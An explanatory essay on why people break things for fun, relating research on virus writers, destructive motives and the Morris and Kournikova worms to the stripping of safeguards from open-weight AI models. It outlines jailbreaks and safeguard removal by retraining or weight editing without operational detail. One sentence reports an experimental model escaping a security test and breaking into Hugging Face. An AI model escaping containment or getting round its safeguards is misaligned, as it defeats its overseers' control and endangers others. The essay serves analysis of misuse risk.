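# Why people break things for fun, and what that predicts about misuse of open-weight AI models

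## What does it mean to break things for fun, and why ask about open-weight models?

Since the 1970s, some people have written computer viruses, programs that copy themselves between machines or disks, and others have broken into other people's computers. Many did it out of curiosity or boredom, or to impress their friends, rather than for money or revenge. Researchers have studied them for more than thirty years, and the findings may now bear on a newer pastime, getting artificial intelligence (AI) models to do what their makers trained them to refuse. Anyone can download and alter some of these models for free, and little of what happens to them afterwards is visible.

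Rich Skrenta, a ninth-grader near Pittsburgh, liked to alter the floppy disks he swapped with friends so that taunting messages came up on their screens. Many of the friends stopped taking his disks. Over a winter break he worked out how to make the messages spread by themselves, and early in 1982 he released the resulting program, Elk Cloner, at his school and a local computer club. *The Program with a Personality* (Levy and Crandall, 2020) describes it as the first virus to circulate among personal computers in the wild, meaning on the machines of people who had not asked for it. It showed a poem on every fiftieth start of an infected disk. "It was some dumb little practical joke," Skrenta said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007). According to Levy and Crandall, he also grew curious about how the virus travelled, and gave each new batch of disks its own serial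 number so that he could tell which release had caused any infection he found.

The present-day counterpart is a hobbyist who downloads an AI model, runs a free program that removes its tendency to refuse, and posts the altered copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, identified 3,471 such models from January 2024 to March 2026, and 61% of the accounts that made them had published exactly one. Those people could have been trying something once to see whether it worked, or each could have needed one model for one purpose, and upload counts alone don't show which.

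### The motives

Breaking something for fun here means making a system do what its owner or designer meant to prevent, when the reward is the activity itself or other people's reactions. "Fun" is shorthand for five motives. Curiosity is wanting to know how a thing works or what will happen if one interferes with it. Challenge is wanting to find out whether one can do it, which makes harder targets more appealing. Amusement is getting a laugh, often at somebody's expense. Status is being admired for one's skill, and belonging is having a place in a group. The same friends often provide both, but a person can have a secure place in a group that does not much admire them.

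These motives differ from money, revenge and ideology. Someone who acts for money wants what the act will earn, someone who acts from revenge wants a particular person or organisation to suffer, and someone who acts from ideology believes the act serves a cause.

Most of these motives appear in *Throwback Thursday* (Gordon, 1999). Gordon, an IBM researcher who spent much of the 1990s talking to virus writers, lists intellectual curiosity, political protest, admiration for a peer or a sweetheart, marking turf between rival groups, and the need for peer approval. One virus writer, after much thought, told Gordon the best explanation was that viruses were a "hobby", like tennis or stamp collecting. The same person said the usual claim that viruses are written for educational purposes was a lie, and admitted to having told it in an interview. Anyone who relies on hackers' accounts of their own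 motives has to allow for such lies.

A single act also tends to have several motives. Gordon recounts that in the early years a few antivirus researchers would announce that virus writers were too stupid to build a virus that did some particular thing, and soon a virus that did it, or tried to, would appear. Challenge, status and revenge all played a part, and probably not even the virus's writer could have said how much each mattered. Brain, a virus that two brothers in Pakistan wrote in 1986, was supposedly meant to punish people who spread pirated software, but it also displayed the telephone number of the brothers' computer shop, for repairs. The Mail & Guardian quotes a writer known as Veggietailz, who posted a nasty variant of the Melissa e-mail virus, as saying, "I had several motivations for writing this".

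The people who now remove refusals from AI models are also hard to sort by motive. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program that automates the job. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Weidmann gives an ideological reason for writing it: a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and this makes for "a stifling intellectual climate". Enjoyment of tinkering may also be part of the motive.

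Motives matter in practice because a deterrent has to act on them. Gordon's *The Generic Virus Writer* includes a long interview with a former virus writer, who said that he wrote more when he was bored and stopped mainly because he no longer had the time. A heavier fine would have done little to deter him, but something else to do might have stopped him sooner. A policy of steering people towards a legal activity that meets the same motive is called diversion.

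### Models, safeguards and two ways round them

The AI model behind a chatbot consists largely of its weights, the many numerical parameters set during training. Hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on their owners' servers, and the public uses them through a website, an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has released, so anyone can download and modify it (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for models whose developers also release the training data and code.

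Safeguards are whatever a developer adds to make a model refuse harmful requests, and there are two kinds. Training puts the tendency to refuse in the model's weights. Filters are separate software that checks what people ask and what the model answers. The owner of a hosted model controls both. When people download an open-weight model, the trained tendency to refuse comes with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use filters.

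People can get around a model's safety training in two ways. The first is a jailbreak, which is wording or some other input that gets the model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. Writing the request as a poem has worked, for example. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same refusals. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models.

Safeguard removal changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses. Outsiders can do this only if they have a copy of the weights. One method retrains the model on examples in which it complies. Another, abliteration, edits the weights directly, without retraining on harmful examples. An open-weight model published after either change is called an uncensored model, and people who download one don't need skill at persuading it to comply. Built-in safeguards have so far been a weak obstacle. A team from the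 University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that it could alter every one to get past its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

None of this is misuse in itself. Refusals also get in the way of honest work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first took the malicious code to commercial American models, then turned to a Chinese open-weight model when they refused to analyse some of it. A researcher told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that police may want a model without safeguards to simulate a terrorist attack.

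### What changes once the weights are public

The owner of a hosted model can log what people ask it. Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Such screening often fails, and people have planned mass violence with the help of ordinary hosted chatbots, but a log gives someone the chance to notice misuse. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine without needing an internet connection, so its developer can't see what people ask it.

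Someone running a downloaded copy of a model also has no account to close, so they never have to switch services to keep using it. A person banned from one hosted service may go to another, which criminologists call displacement, but each move takes some effort and risks another ban.

The last difference is that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, and neither can uncensored versions. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can tighten the safeguards for every user at once, or withdraw it. Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn this way, partly because redistributors repackage models that others have altered and publish them again in forms that run on home computers. One of the busiest, an account named Triangle104, had published 936 such packages before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs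 found that copies remained elsewhere. Similarly, Skrenta was still hearing of Elk Cloner victims nearly a decade after he released it, including a sailor in the first Gulf War.

The missing logs are also a reason to study earlier hackers. Nobody can draw a sample of the people who run uncensored models at home, so reporters have relied on boasts in chat rooms and posts on crime forums. Virus writers hid too, but Gordon got about sixty people in their circle to talk about themselves, and others have since followed young hackers through surveys and court records. If the motives are the same, that research is the best available guide to the people running uncensored models. Understanding them is more urgent now that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in hacking ability, according to a UK AI Security Institute estimate that Hedlin cites.

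### From interest to harm

A motive may explain why someone starts but predict poorly how far they go. Misuse can be split into five stages. The first is interest, when a person hears that something is possible and wants to try it. The second is making, which means writing the virus, finding the jailbreak or altering the model. The third is publishing it where others can get it, and the fourth is using it against a real target. The fifth is harm, when somebody ends up worse off. People drop out at every stage. A 16-year-old in Gordon's study had written some twenty viruses, and he believed that three or four of them had been found in the wild.

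A hypothetical example shows how people dropping out affects prediction. Suppose 1,000 people read about safeguard removal and want to try it, 900 out of curiosity and 100 for money.

| Stage | Curious | Want money |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 900 | 100 |
| Making an uncensored model | 90 | 5 |
| Publishing it | 30 | 1 |
| Using such a model against someone | 3 | 40 |
| Doing harm | 1 | 20 |

Curiosity predicts making a model rather well here. One in ten curious people makes one, compared with one in twenty of those after money, and the curious account for 90 of the 95 makers. At the last stage the order reverses, and one in 900 of the curious does harm, compared with one in five of those after money. Anyone who studied only the makers would therefore wrongly conclude that curiosity is the motive to worry about.

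The table's columns are connected, however. Forty people used a model for money, but only five of them had made one, so at least 35 relied on somebody else's work, and 30 of the 31 published models came from the curious. These 35 are low-skill users, people who depend on tools that others have made. Hackers call them "script kiddies" or "skids". Such users are not new. For instance, the customers of a booter, a paid website that knocks a chosen target offline by flooding it with traffic, don't need to know how it works. The chance that a curious person will do harm can therefore be very different from the chance that what they publish will lead to harm. Virus writers used to deny that harm done with the viruses they published was their concern. One argument that Gordon collected was that they forced nobody to download their viruses, and that what people did with them was "up to the individual".

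Once a virus is released, it needs no further decision from anyone, so release alone can cause harm, intended or not. Some disks that carried Elk Cloner crashed or would not start, possibly because the virus overwrote space that belonged to the operating system, and nothing suggests that Skrenta wanted that. An uncensored model does nothing until someone runs it and asks for something, so in this respect a careless publisher of models is less dangerous than a careless publisher of viruses. But a model will help with tasks that the person who altered it never thought of, while a virus does roughly what its author built it to do.

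To judge how far the old motives predict misuse, we need to consider three groups separately. People who jailbreak models don't change the weights, and they do much of their work on hosted services, where the owner can watch them. People who remove safeguards act at the stages of making and publishing, and their uploads leave public traces. People who use dangerous capabilities, to attack a computer network or to plan violence, act at the stages of using and doing harm, and we know the least about them. One person can belong to all three groups, but need not. Cybercriminals increasingly use uncensored models to run malicious services, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), and they can get those models ready-made from people who made them for quite different reasons.

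## Why do people enjoy breaking things?

Psychologists and economists have studied destruction for fun by letting people damage something small, such as a stranger's pay, or set off something unpleasant, such as an electric shock. These experiments let researchers separate motives that a virus writer may feel all at once, and see when people stop. This helps predict misuse, because a motive that fades after one try should lead to less harm than one that grows with practice.

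### Curiosity

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, explained curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that people get when they notice a gap in what they know. The theory had to account for why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with acting on impulse, and why the answer is often disappointing. Someone who spends all night getting into a computer and then finds nothing worth reading on it fits this pattern.

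If Loewenstein is right, people should stop once they have their answer, or sooner if something else catches their attention. But an answer can raise a new question, as it did for Skrenta once Elk Cloner was spreading.

Curiosity can also lead people to do things they expect to be unpleasant. Hsee and Ruan (2016) tested this in four experiments in *The Pandora Effect*. In one, 54 students were free to click some electric-shock pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study, while they waited (Association for Psychological Science, *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*). Live pens gave a 60-volt shock, and the rest did nothing. Some students could tell from coloured stickers which pens were live, while others saw only yellow stickers, which meant that a pen might do either. In the pen experiments, participants clicked 42% of the pens when the outcome was uncertain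 and 14% when they knew what would happen (Scientific American, *Why People Try Repulsive Things*).

Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes another experiment, in which 53 students sat at screens with 48 buttons that played sounds. The buttons were labelled "nails" for fingernails on a chalkboard, "water" for running water, or "?" for one or the other. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than those who had known what to expect.

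Hsee has suggested that the same urge may help explain why scientists look for ways to make new weapons of mass destruction, perhaps "without sufficient attention to potential risks". The worry is reasonable, but the pen experiments are weak evidence for it because a student who clicked a pen hurt nobody else. They show that curiosity can outweigh a person's own comfort, but they didn't test whether it can outweigh concern for a victim.

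Later work supports the basic finding. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) found that people would risk electric shocks to learn how a magic trick worked. In the lottery experiments in *Curiosity or savouring?*, people grew more curious as the outcome became less certain, whether they stood to win or lose, though they were somewhat less curious about losses.

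Some of the best evidence on when curiosity stops comes from experiments in which people could give themselves electric shocks. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), researchers left participants alone with their thoughts and a device that gave four types of shock. Most of those who used it tried all four, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a version where they had sampled each strength beforehand, as Loewenstein's theory predicts. But in every experiment a few people gave themselves hundreds of shocks, possibly to test how much they could take. They must have had little left to learn by then, so challenge may keep people going after their curiosity is satisfied.

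### Destroying other people's money

Economists measure destructiveness by letting people reduce each other's pay. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four and had them bet for winnings. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet got more money to bet with and a cash gift. By the last stage, they held about £11 each on average, and the other two held about £6. Everyone could then secretly "burn" the others' money, paying 2p to 25p for each pound destroyed. No one could gain money by burning, but 62.5% of participants did it, and the average person lost nearly half of their earnings. The price made no detectable difference to whether people burned at all.

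Much of this burning looks motivated more by grievance than by fun. The two poorer players targeted money that others had received as a gift much more than money won by betting. The richer players expected to be attacked, and one of them wrote, "So I fried them first (1000 each!), heh, heh, heh". The laugh suggests some amusement, but the player gave fear as the reason.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove grievance as a motive. They paid 40 students in the Netherlands 80 cents for each magazine advertisement they rated, and paired them anonymously for up to ten rounds. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's pay without gaining or losing any money. In the open version, students could see how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, the pay was €1.20, but students also lost a random amount between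 nothing and €1.60, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner had destroyed anything.

Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Destruction jumped in the last round of both versions, when nobody could retaliate, and Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that fear of retaliation, not kindness, had restrained students in the open version. What students destroyed in the hidden version bore no relation to how much they had just lost, which counts against revenge as a motive. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to the pleasure of being nasty and mention computer viruses as an everyday example.

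They also acknowledged that students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. When Abbink and Herrmann ran a single-round version in which destruction cost something, 25.8% of people destroyed money when the culprit was hidden, and 10% did so in the open. Hiding the culprit still increased destruction, though by less than in the earlier experiment. More than half of those who destroyed money in secret expected their partner to do the same.

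Researchers can remove that fear by letting only one player destroy anything, but the results conflict. Abbink and de Haan found no destruction in such a game, compared with 77.8% when both players could destroy. Simunovic and colleagues found 4%, compared with about half. But Kessler and colleagues found 15.5%, and Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago found about 11%. So probably between almost nobody and one in six people will hurt a stranger purely for the sake of it, far below the 39.4% of decisions that were destructive in the original hidden game.

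The amount of damage and its cost to the attacker may explain part of the disagreement. In Abbink and de Haan's game, attackers paid to wipe out everything the other player had earned. In the game that Jeon and Mago helped to run, destruction was free. Some people who would damage a stranger's earnings for free may refuse to pay to wipe them out.

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' money in about 30% of the cases where they could. Publication bias doesn't seem to have inflated this figure, since any bias ran toward lower rates. But the figure doesn't measure enjoyment, because it includes games built around feuds, where the rate was 60%, and many games in which players had reason to feel cheated or afraid.

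Being watched reduced destruction by about 15 percentage points in the pooled data, though the estimate is imprecise. The effect depended on whether other participants and the experimenters could see, and being visible only to the victim had no clear effect. People may also destroy more when their actions are hidden only from other participants than when they are completely secret. In an experiment by Vorlaufer in rural Namibia, which Jeon and Mago describe, 15.8% of people destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person what they had done. The rate was 29.8% when only the other participants could not find out, and 19.4% when the experimenter could not find out either.

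People can be more destructive in groups. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer et al.) found that the share who chose to destroy rose from roughly 4% to 13% when they acted as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to one person. The share fell again when members had to justify themselves to each other. A hacking crew or a chat room could therefore encourage or restrain harm, depending on whether members have to justify their actions to each other.

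### Boredom

In most of these games the participants had little else to do. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) examined whether boredom makes people cruel. In surveys of about 3,500 people, those who were more easily bored also reported more sadism, meaning harming others for pleasure. The pattern held among internet trolls, soldiers and parents. Surveys can't establish which causes which, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they made people bored.

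*People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers took away 129 people's phones and sat them in cubicles to watch either 20 minutes of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Beside each person were three maggots, in cups with names on them, and a coffee grinder that the researchers had secretly made harmless. Of the thirteen people who put maggots through the grinder, twelve were watching the waterfall. Boredom made a large difference, but most of the bored people still left the maggots alone.

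In online experiments, participants watched a dull or an interesting video and could change another person's pay. When they could only cut the pay or leave it alone, boredom led to more cuts even among people with the lowest sadism scores. When they could either raise or cut it, boredom led to more cuts only among people who scored high on sadism, so having a harmless alternative was enough to keep boredom from making most people crueler.

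Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer similarly found in *What Drives Destruction?* (2020) that giving people a second activity alongside a destruction game cut the damage almost to zero, as did describing the money as the group's shared property. If boredom is the motive, people should stop when they have something better to do, much as Gordon's former virus writer did when he ran out of spare time.

However, one experiment suggests that a pleasant alternative may not be enough if it is also dull. *New psychology research reveals a disturbing side effect of boredom* (Setionago, 2024) describes a Maastricht University study, also with 129 participants, in which some had to write the word "Abramson" over and over. They could play themselves birdsong or a screaming pig whenever they liked, and they chose the pig more often than people with less tedious writing tasks did. This was not sadism, because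 nobody else suffered. Pfattheicher and colleagues found that a wish for novelty and excitement accounted for the effect of boredom, so a legal substitute for hacking would probably have to be exciting too.

### Vandalism, thrills and edgework

Outside the laboratory, three theories explain the appeal of breaking things in different ways. In *An Aesthetic Theory of Vandalism* (1978), the psychologists Vernon Allen and David Greenberger proposed that people enjoy destroying an object for much the same reasons that they enjoy art. A window breaks suddenly and loudly, into a complicated pattern that nobody can fully predict. Existing damage can encourage more. On this theory, people stop when the results become predictable, so a school could protect its windows by choosing a material that breaks in a dull, predictable way. The Elk Cloner virus provided a small spectacle by displaying a poem.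 The theory explains less about removing an AI model's safeguards, which causes no visible damage, although the model's answers may be surprising for a while.

The sociologist Jack Katz was more interested in the appeal of getting away with it. In *Seductions of Crime* (1988), he drew on students' accounts of shoplifting, vandalism and joyriding, and called this appeal "sneaky thrills". Something starts to look tempting, the person has to act normally in front of anyone who might notice, and success brings a rush of euphoria. The goods often matter little. This account predicts that many people will stop when they are caught, because they can no longer treat it as a private game and continuing would mean accepting that they are thieves. It also predicts less of a thrill when there is nobody to fool, so someone who alters a downloaded model at home should feel less of it than someone secretly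 exploring a company's network.

Another sociologist, Stephen Lyng, studied skydivers, and in *Edgework* (1990) described people who deliberately go close to death or disaster and rely on their skill to get back. They enjoy keeping control when a mistake would be catastrophic, and tend to dislike risks that skill can't affect, such as gambling. As they improve, a jump that once frightened them becomes routine and they look for a harder one. Lyng's theory therefore predicts that people will take greater risks until they lose confidence in their skill or decide that survival has become a matter of luck. Hackers often describe a similar rush from beating a difficult system, so the theory also implies that a higher risk of arrest could make hacking more attractive to people who think they are good enough to avoid being caught.

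Katz and Lyng both learned mainly from people who had already taken up the activity. We can use their work to explain why those people liked it, but not to estimate how many others would.

### From small stakes to serious harm

No ethical experiment can give people the chance to do serious damage, so we can only guess how results from experiments with cents and maggots apply to hospitals and power grids. Some other doubts about the experiments are less serious than they look. Jeon and Mago cite a comparison by Masclet and Rebière in which people destroyed slightly less when the money was real than when it was hypothetical, but responded to prices and inequality in the same way. Destruction also isn't confined to students in laboratories. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratory ones. When Prediger and colleagues ran a destruction game with livestock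 herders in Namibia, 40% of those from poor grazing land destroyed money, compared with 23.3% of those from better land.

The percentages are still a bad guide to how many people would do harm elsewhere, because they depend heavily on the other options people have. Medical Xpress (2013) reports an experiment in which psychologists made 71 people choose between unpleasant jobs. Of the 71 people, 26.8% chose to kill bugs in a grinder, another 26.8% chose to help with the killing, and the rest chose to clean toilets or endure pain. In the maggot experiment, where people were free to do nothing, only one in ten used the grinder. Both groups were also in a university laboratory, and some people may have suspected that the researchers wouldn't let them kill anything.

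Effort probably matters more for predicting serious harm. Discover's *What happens when you give a sadist a cup of bugs* describes a second experiment by the psychologists who ran the bug experiment, in which people could hurt an innocent stranger. People with various unpleasant traits did so when it was easy, but only the sadists did when they had to work for the opportunity. Most real attacks on computers take much more work than pressing a button in a laboratory, which should put off many people who are merely bored or curious. A ready-made tool removes some of that work, so it also weakens the deterrent.

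## Who wrote computer viruses, and how many of them did harm?

Some people wrote viruses for years, much longer than a laboratory experiment lasts. In the early 1990s the press often portrayed virus writers as sociopaths or terrorists, and their boasts about destruction encouraged this. Sarah Gordon got to know several of them after a virus infected her computer, and they didn't treat her as their reputation suggested they would. In Frontline's *Studying the Psychology of Virus Writers and Hackers*, she says this mismatch led her to study them.

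### Four virus writers

In 1994 Gordon sent a survey to 47 virus writers through underground bulletin boards (dial-up message services) in the United States, South America, Europe and Australia. Eighteen filled it in. Another 43 people in the same circles declined to fill it in but agreed to talk about their motives and histories, and three sent hostile replies.

The survey covered parents, friends, school and work, and it included a moral dilemma from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Heinz's wife is dying, and he cannot afford a drug that might save her. The pharmacist who discovered it charges $2,000 a dose, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals it. Kohlberg cared less about whether people approved of the theft than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages that people pass through in order as they grow up.

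| Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment |
| 2 | It brings a reward or satisfies a need |
| 3 | The motive is good, and other people approve |
| 4 | It keeps society's rules |
| 5 | It serves the welfare of the many, under impartial rules |
| 6 | It follows universal principles that one has chosen for oneself |

Kohlberg and his colleagues had found that most criminals were at stages 1 and 2 of moral development, and most other people were at stages 3 and 4. If virus writers were much like other criminals, most of them should also have been at stages 1 and 2.

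Gordon described one person from each of four groups. The adolescent was the 16-year-old who had written about twenty viruses, a polite boy from a comfortable home who felt "almost sorry" for the people whose computers they infected. He thought Heinz was right to steal because it was for a good cause, which put him at stage 2. The college student, aged 18, had read Kant and Mill and believed that people should be free to do what they like if they harm nobody. He admitted he sometimes fell short of this, and he scored at stage 4.

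The adult had a professional job and called virus writing pointless, but he distributed viruses anyway, pointing out that this was "not illegal". He also reasoned at stage 4. The last of the four, the former virus writer, had stopped when he ran out of time. When Gordon asked whether his viruses had been destructive, he answered, "They can't be!" He scored at stages 4 and 5, and occasionally 6.

Gordon concluded that there was no typical virus writer, and that the young ones were ethically normal for their age. The adult virus writers seemed to lag behind other adults. None of them regularly reasoned at stage 5 of Kohlberg's stages of moral development, while the adults she recruited for comparison, who had never written a virus, did.

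These verdicts are less reliable than they sound. Gordon reports that 80% of ten-year-olds' moral judgements fall at stage 2, so it was generous to call a 16-year-old at that stage normal. She also notes that adult men are typically at stage 4, which is where the supposedly backward adult was. Gordon later acknowledged that Kohlberg's scale ignores differences between cultures in what counts as moral. She had no way to check who had written what, and people who agree to a long conversation with a researcher may be nicer than those who refuse.

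A better-supported finding is that moral views were a poor guide to behaviour. The adolescent, the student and the former writer all disliked destructive code, yet all three had released viruses that spread to strangers' computers. They seem to have thought of harm as deleted files and overlooked the hours people would spend removing even a virus that deleted nothing. The former writer said he hadn't thought about the morality of it at the time. The two youngest didn't want to hurt anyone in particular, whereas the adults tended to name "Society" as their enemy.

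### Growing out of it

Gordon expected the younger writers to stop as they matured, as most teenagers grow out of other delinquency. Criminologists call this ageing out. When she followed her subjects up in 1996, the college student had stopped. After a user who had caught one of his viruses confronted him, he said publicly that writing viruses was wrong whatever the intention. He held to this under pressure from his friends and went to work in the software industry. The adolescent was also telling his friends that virus writing was wrong, but he had moved on to distributing other people's viruses, and the adult was still distributing viruses.

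As of 1999, the student and the former writer had stayed out of virus writing, and Gordon had lost touch with the adult. She could confirm that one of the three people still involved in 1994 had left, but not the other two. That is weak evidence that virus writers age out, though she saw the same pattern among her wider contacts. Gordon wrote that most members of the old virus-writing groups had grown up and moved on, some to jobs with computers. She told Frontline that people who had once published viruses came to see "It's not my responsibility" as an excuse.

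New teenagers kept replacing the virus writers who aged out of the scene, and some of the newcomers were older. In the early days the groups consisted mostly of young men from their mid-teens to their early twenties, but by 1999 the average age in one well-known group was 23, and its oldest member was 33. In 1996 Gordon had warned of a "New Age" virus writer, who was older, more skilled and less inclined to sign his work. Adults who see nothing wrong with viruses have no moral reason to give them up as they get older. Gordon suspected that experimenting with viruses had become more acceptable, partly because they were now so easy to get.

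The turnover also explains why virus writers kept using the same justifications, since each new group discovered them afresh. They said they were doing research, that information should be free, and that antivirus companies would have no business without them. Gordon replied that store detectives depend on shoplifters in the same way, and nobody admires shoplifters for it. Some writers said they were exposing badly made software, especially Microsoft's. This is a better argument, since publicity can push a company into fixing a flaw. But David Chess, a researcher at IBM, pointed out that a virus doesn't go away when someone fixes a bug, and Gordon added that a person can demonstrate a weakness without code that copies itself. A few writers had a political reason, believing that society depended too heavily on computers.

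### How many viruses got loose

Most computer viruses did no harm. Gordon put the number of known viruses in 1994 at about 4,500, of which roughly 150, or about 3%, were in the wild. The rest were in private collections, on bulletin boards and in the laboratories of antivirus companies. According to Gordon, some virus writers sent a new virus only to antivirus researchers, because they wanted to prove they could write it without releasing it to the public.

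Her later figures are for late 1993, when 71 of about 3,200 known viruses were in the wild (2.2%), and 1999, when about 150 of 30,000 were (0.5%). The 1993 and 1994 figures are hard to reconcile. Either the number in the wild doubled in about a year and then stayed flat for five, or the two counts used different definitions, so the gap between 2% and 3% means little. The fall to 0.5% by 1999 is too big to dismiss, since known viruses increased more than ninefold after 1993 while those in the wild only doubled. Perhaps virus writers became more careful, or perhaps they produced more variants that were too weak to spread.

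The 3% is the share of virus writers who did harm only if every virus had a different author. Gordon knew that many did not, since a writer called Dark Avenger, for instance, wrote several. Gordon guessed that about 100 people had written the 150 viruses in the wild. The share of writers who did harm also depends heavily on how many virus writers there were altogether, which nobody knows.

| Viruses per writer | Total writers | Writers with a virus in the wild | Share of writers |
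|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 150 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 100 | 7% |
| 10 | 450 | 100 | 22% |
| 20 | 225 | 100 | 44% |

The last row assumes that everyone wrote about as many viruses as the 16-year-old. By his own account, at most a fifth of his viruses spread, but that was enough to count him among the people whose viruses reached strangers.

Gordon's four main subjects all had viruses in the wild, but she chose only people who had released one, so her sample can't show how common this was among virus writers. The true share could be almost anywhere from a few per cent to a large minority, or higher if the average writer produced more than twenty viruses.

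The number of viruses in the wild is also a crude measure of harm, because a virus that reached two offices counts as much as Melissa, which got into hundreds of thousands of networked computers in 1999. A few releases probably did most of the damage, so it matters how they differed from the rest.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, without attaching to other software. The Internet then mainly connected universities, laboratories and military sites. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that security on these networks was inadequate. He designed the worm to use little computing time and avoid notice.

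To stop copies from piling up, the worm checked whether each computer already had one, and usually copied itself only onto machines that reported none. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He expected surplus copies to vanish when people shut their computers down, which they typically did every week or two.

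Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a machine already had a copy. A machine that returned "yes" 70 times would gain ten extra copies, and each extra copy would start checking other machines. Computers around the country slowed to a halt or crashed. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

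A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and caused losses of $100,000 to $10 million. Nearly all of the losses came from lost time. A higher figure of 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the Internet, is often repeated. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces this figure to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole network. The worm deleted nothing, although experts told GAO that a few changes would have enabled it to erase files.

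Morris refused to speak to Cornell's investigating commission, so its members had to guess at his motives. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that they thought the act might have been "the unfocused intellectual meandering of a hacker completely absorbed with his creation". They rejected the idea that he had done a public service, because the system's weaknesses were already well known. They also called the act uncharacteristic, because he had previously worked to improve computer security. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *The Nation : Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*, the worm was the work of neither a genius nor a criminal.

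A jury convicted Morris. He argued on appeal that the prosecution should have had to prove he meant to cause damage, but the Second Circuit held that meaning to get into the computers was enough. His sentence remained three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Nobody could have predicted the damage by knowing Morris's motives. With the same curiosity and the same aim, he might have caused little more than a nuisance if he had picked a much larger number than seven. Virus writers often defended each other on these grounds. When people suspected a writer known as VicodinES of creating Melissa, others in the scene told Gordon that he only liked to annoy people and could not have realised how much trouble it would cause. They may have been right, but companies still had to clean up after Melissa.

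### The Anna Kournikova worm

Morris was a skilled programmer, but Jan de Wit didn't need to be one to make a worm in February 2001. De Wit, a 20-year-old who worked in a computer shop in the Dutch town of Sneek, used a virus-making kit, a program that assembles a virus from a few choices by the user. Someone known as Kalamar had written the kit, which was called the Visual Basic Worm Generator. The worm arrived by e-mail, disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova, and anyone who double-clicked it sent a copy to everybody in their address book.

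The Kournikova worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers, according to *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus* (Lambers, 2001), or millions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Many companies shut down their e-mail servers as a precaution (The Register, 2001). But the worm destroyed nothing, and Lambers describes the damage as small compared with that from Melissa or the Love Bug, an e-mail worm of the previous year. The FBI told the court in a letter that the damage came to $166,000, but the court set that figure aside because the letter gave too few details. Even if the FBI was right, that is less than a dollar per infected computer. The court sentenced de Wit, who wrote the worm, to 150 hours of community service.

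De Wit's explanations do not quite agree. Shortly after releasing the worm, he said he had wanted to test a claim that people had learned nothing from the Love Bug, Pinsent Masons reported. In court he said he had posted it "without thinking". He may have thought of the experiment afterwards as a more respectable reason, or he may have played it down when he faced a judge. He certainly had more than a casual interest in viruses, because he had thousands of samples of virus code on his computer, according to Techdirt's *Virus Writer's Conviction Upheld* (2002).

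So a person can have a strong interest in viruses without much skill at writing them. Other hackers were scornful of de Wit, whose nickname was OnTheFly. In *Why OnTheFly Will Land InTheClink*, Gerrie Mansur of the Dutch hacking group Hit2000 calls him "less than a script kiddie" and says that all he did was click five buttons. But Tech Monitor noted that the mayor of Sneek had reportedly made him a tentative job offer because of his programming.

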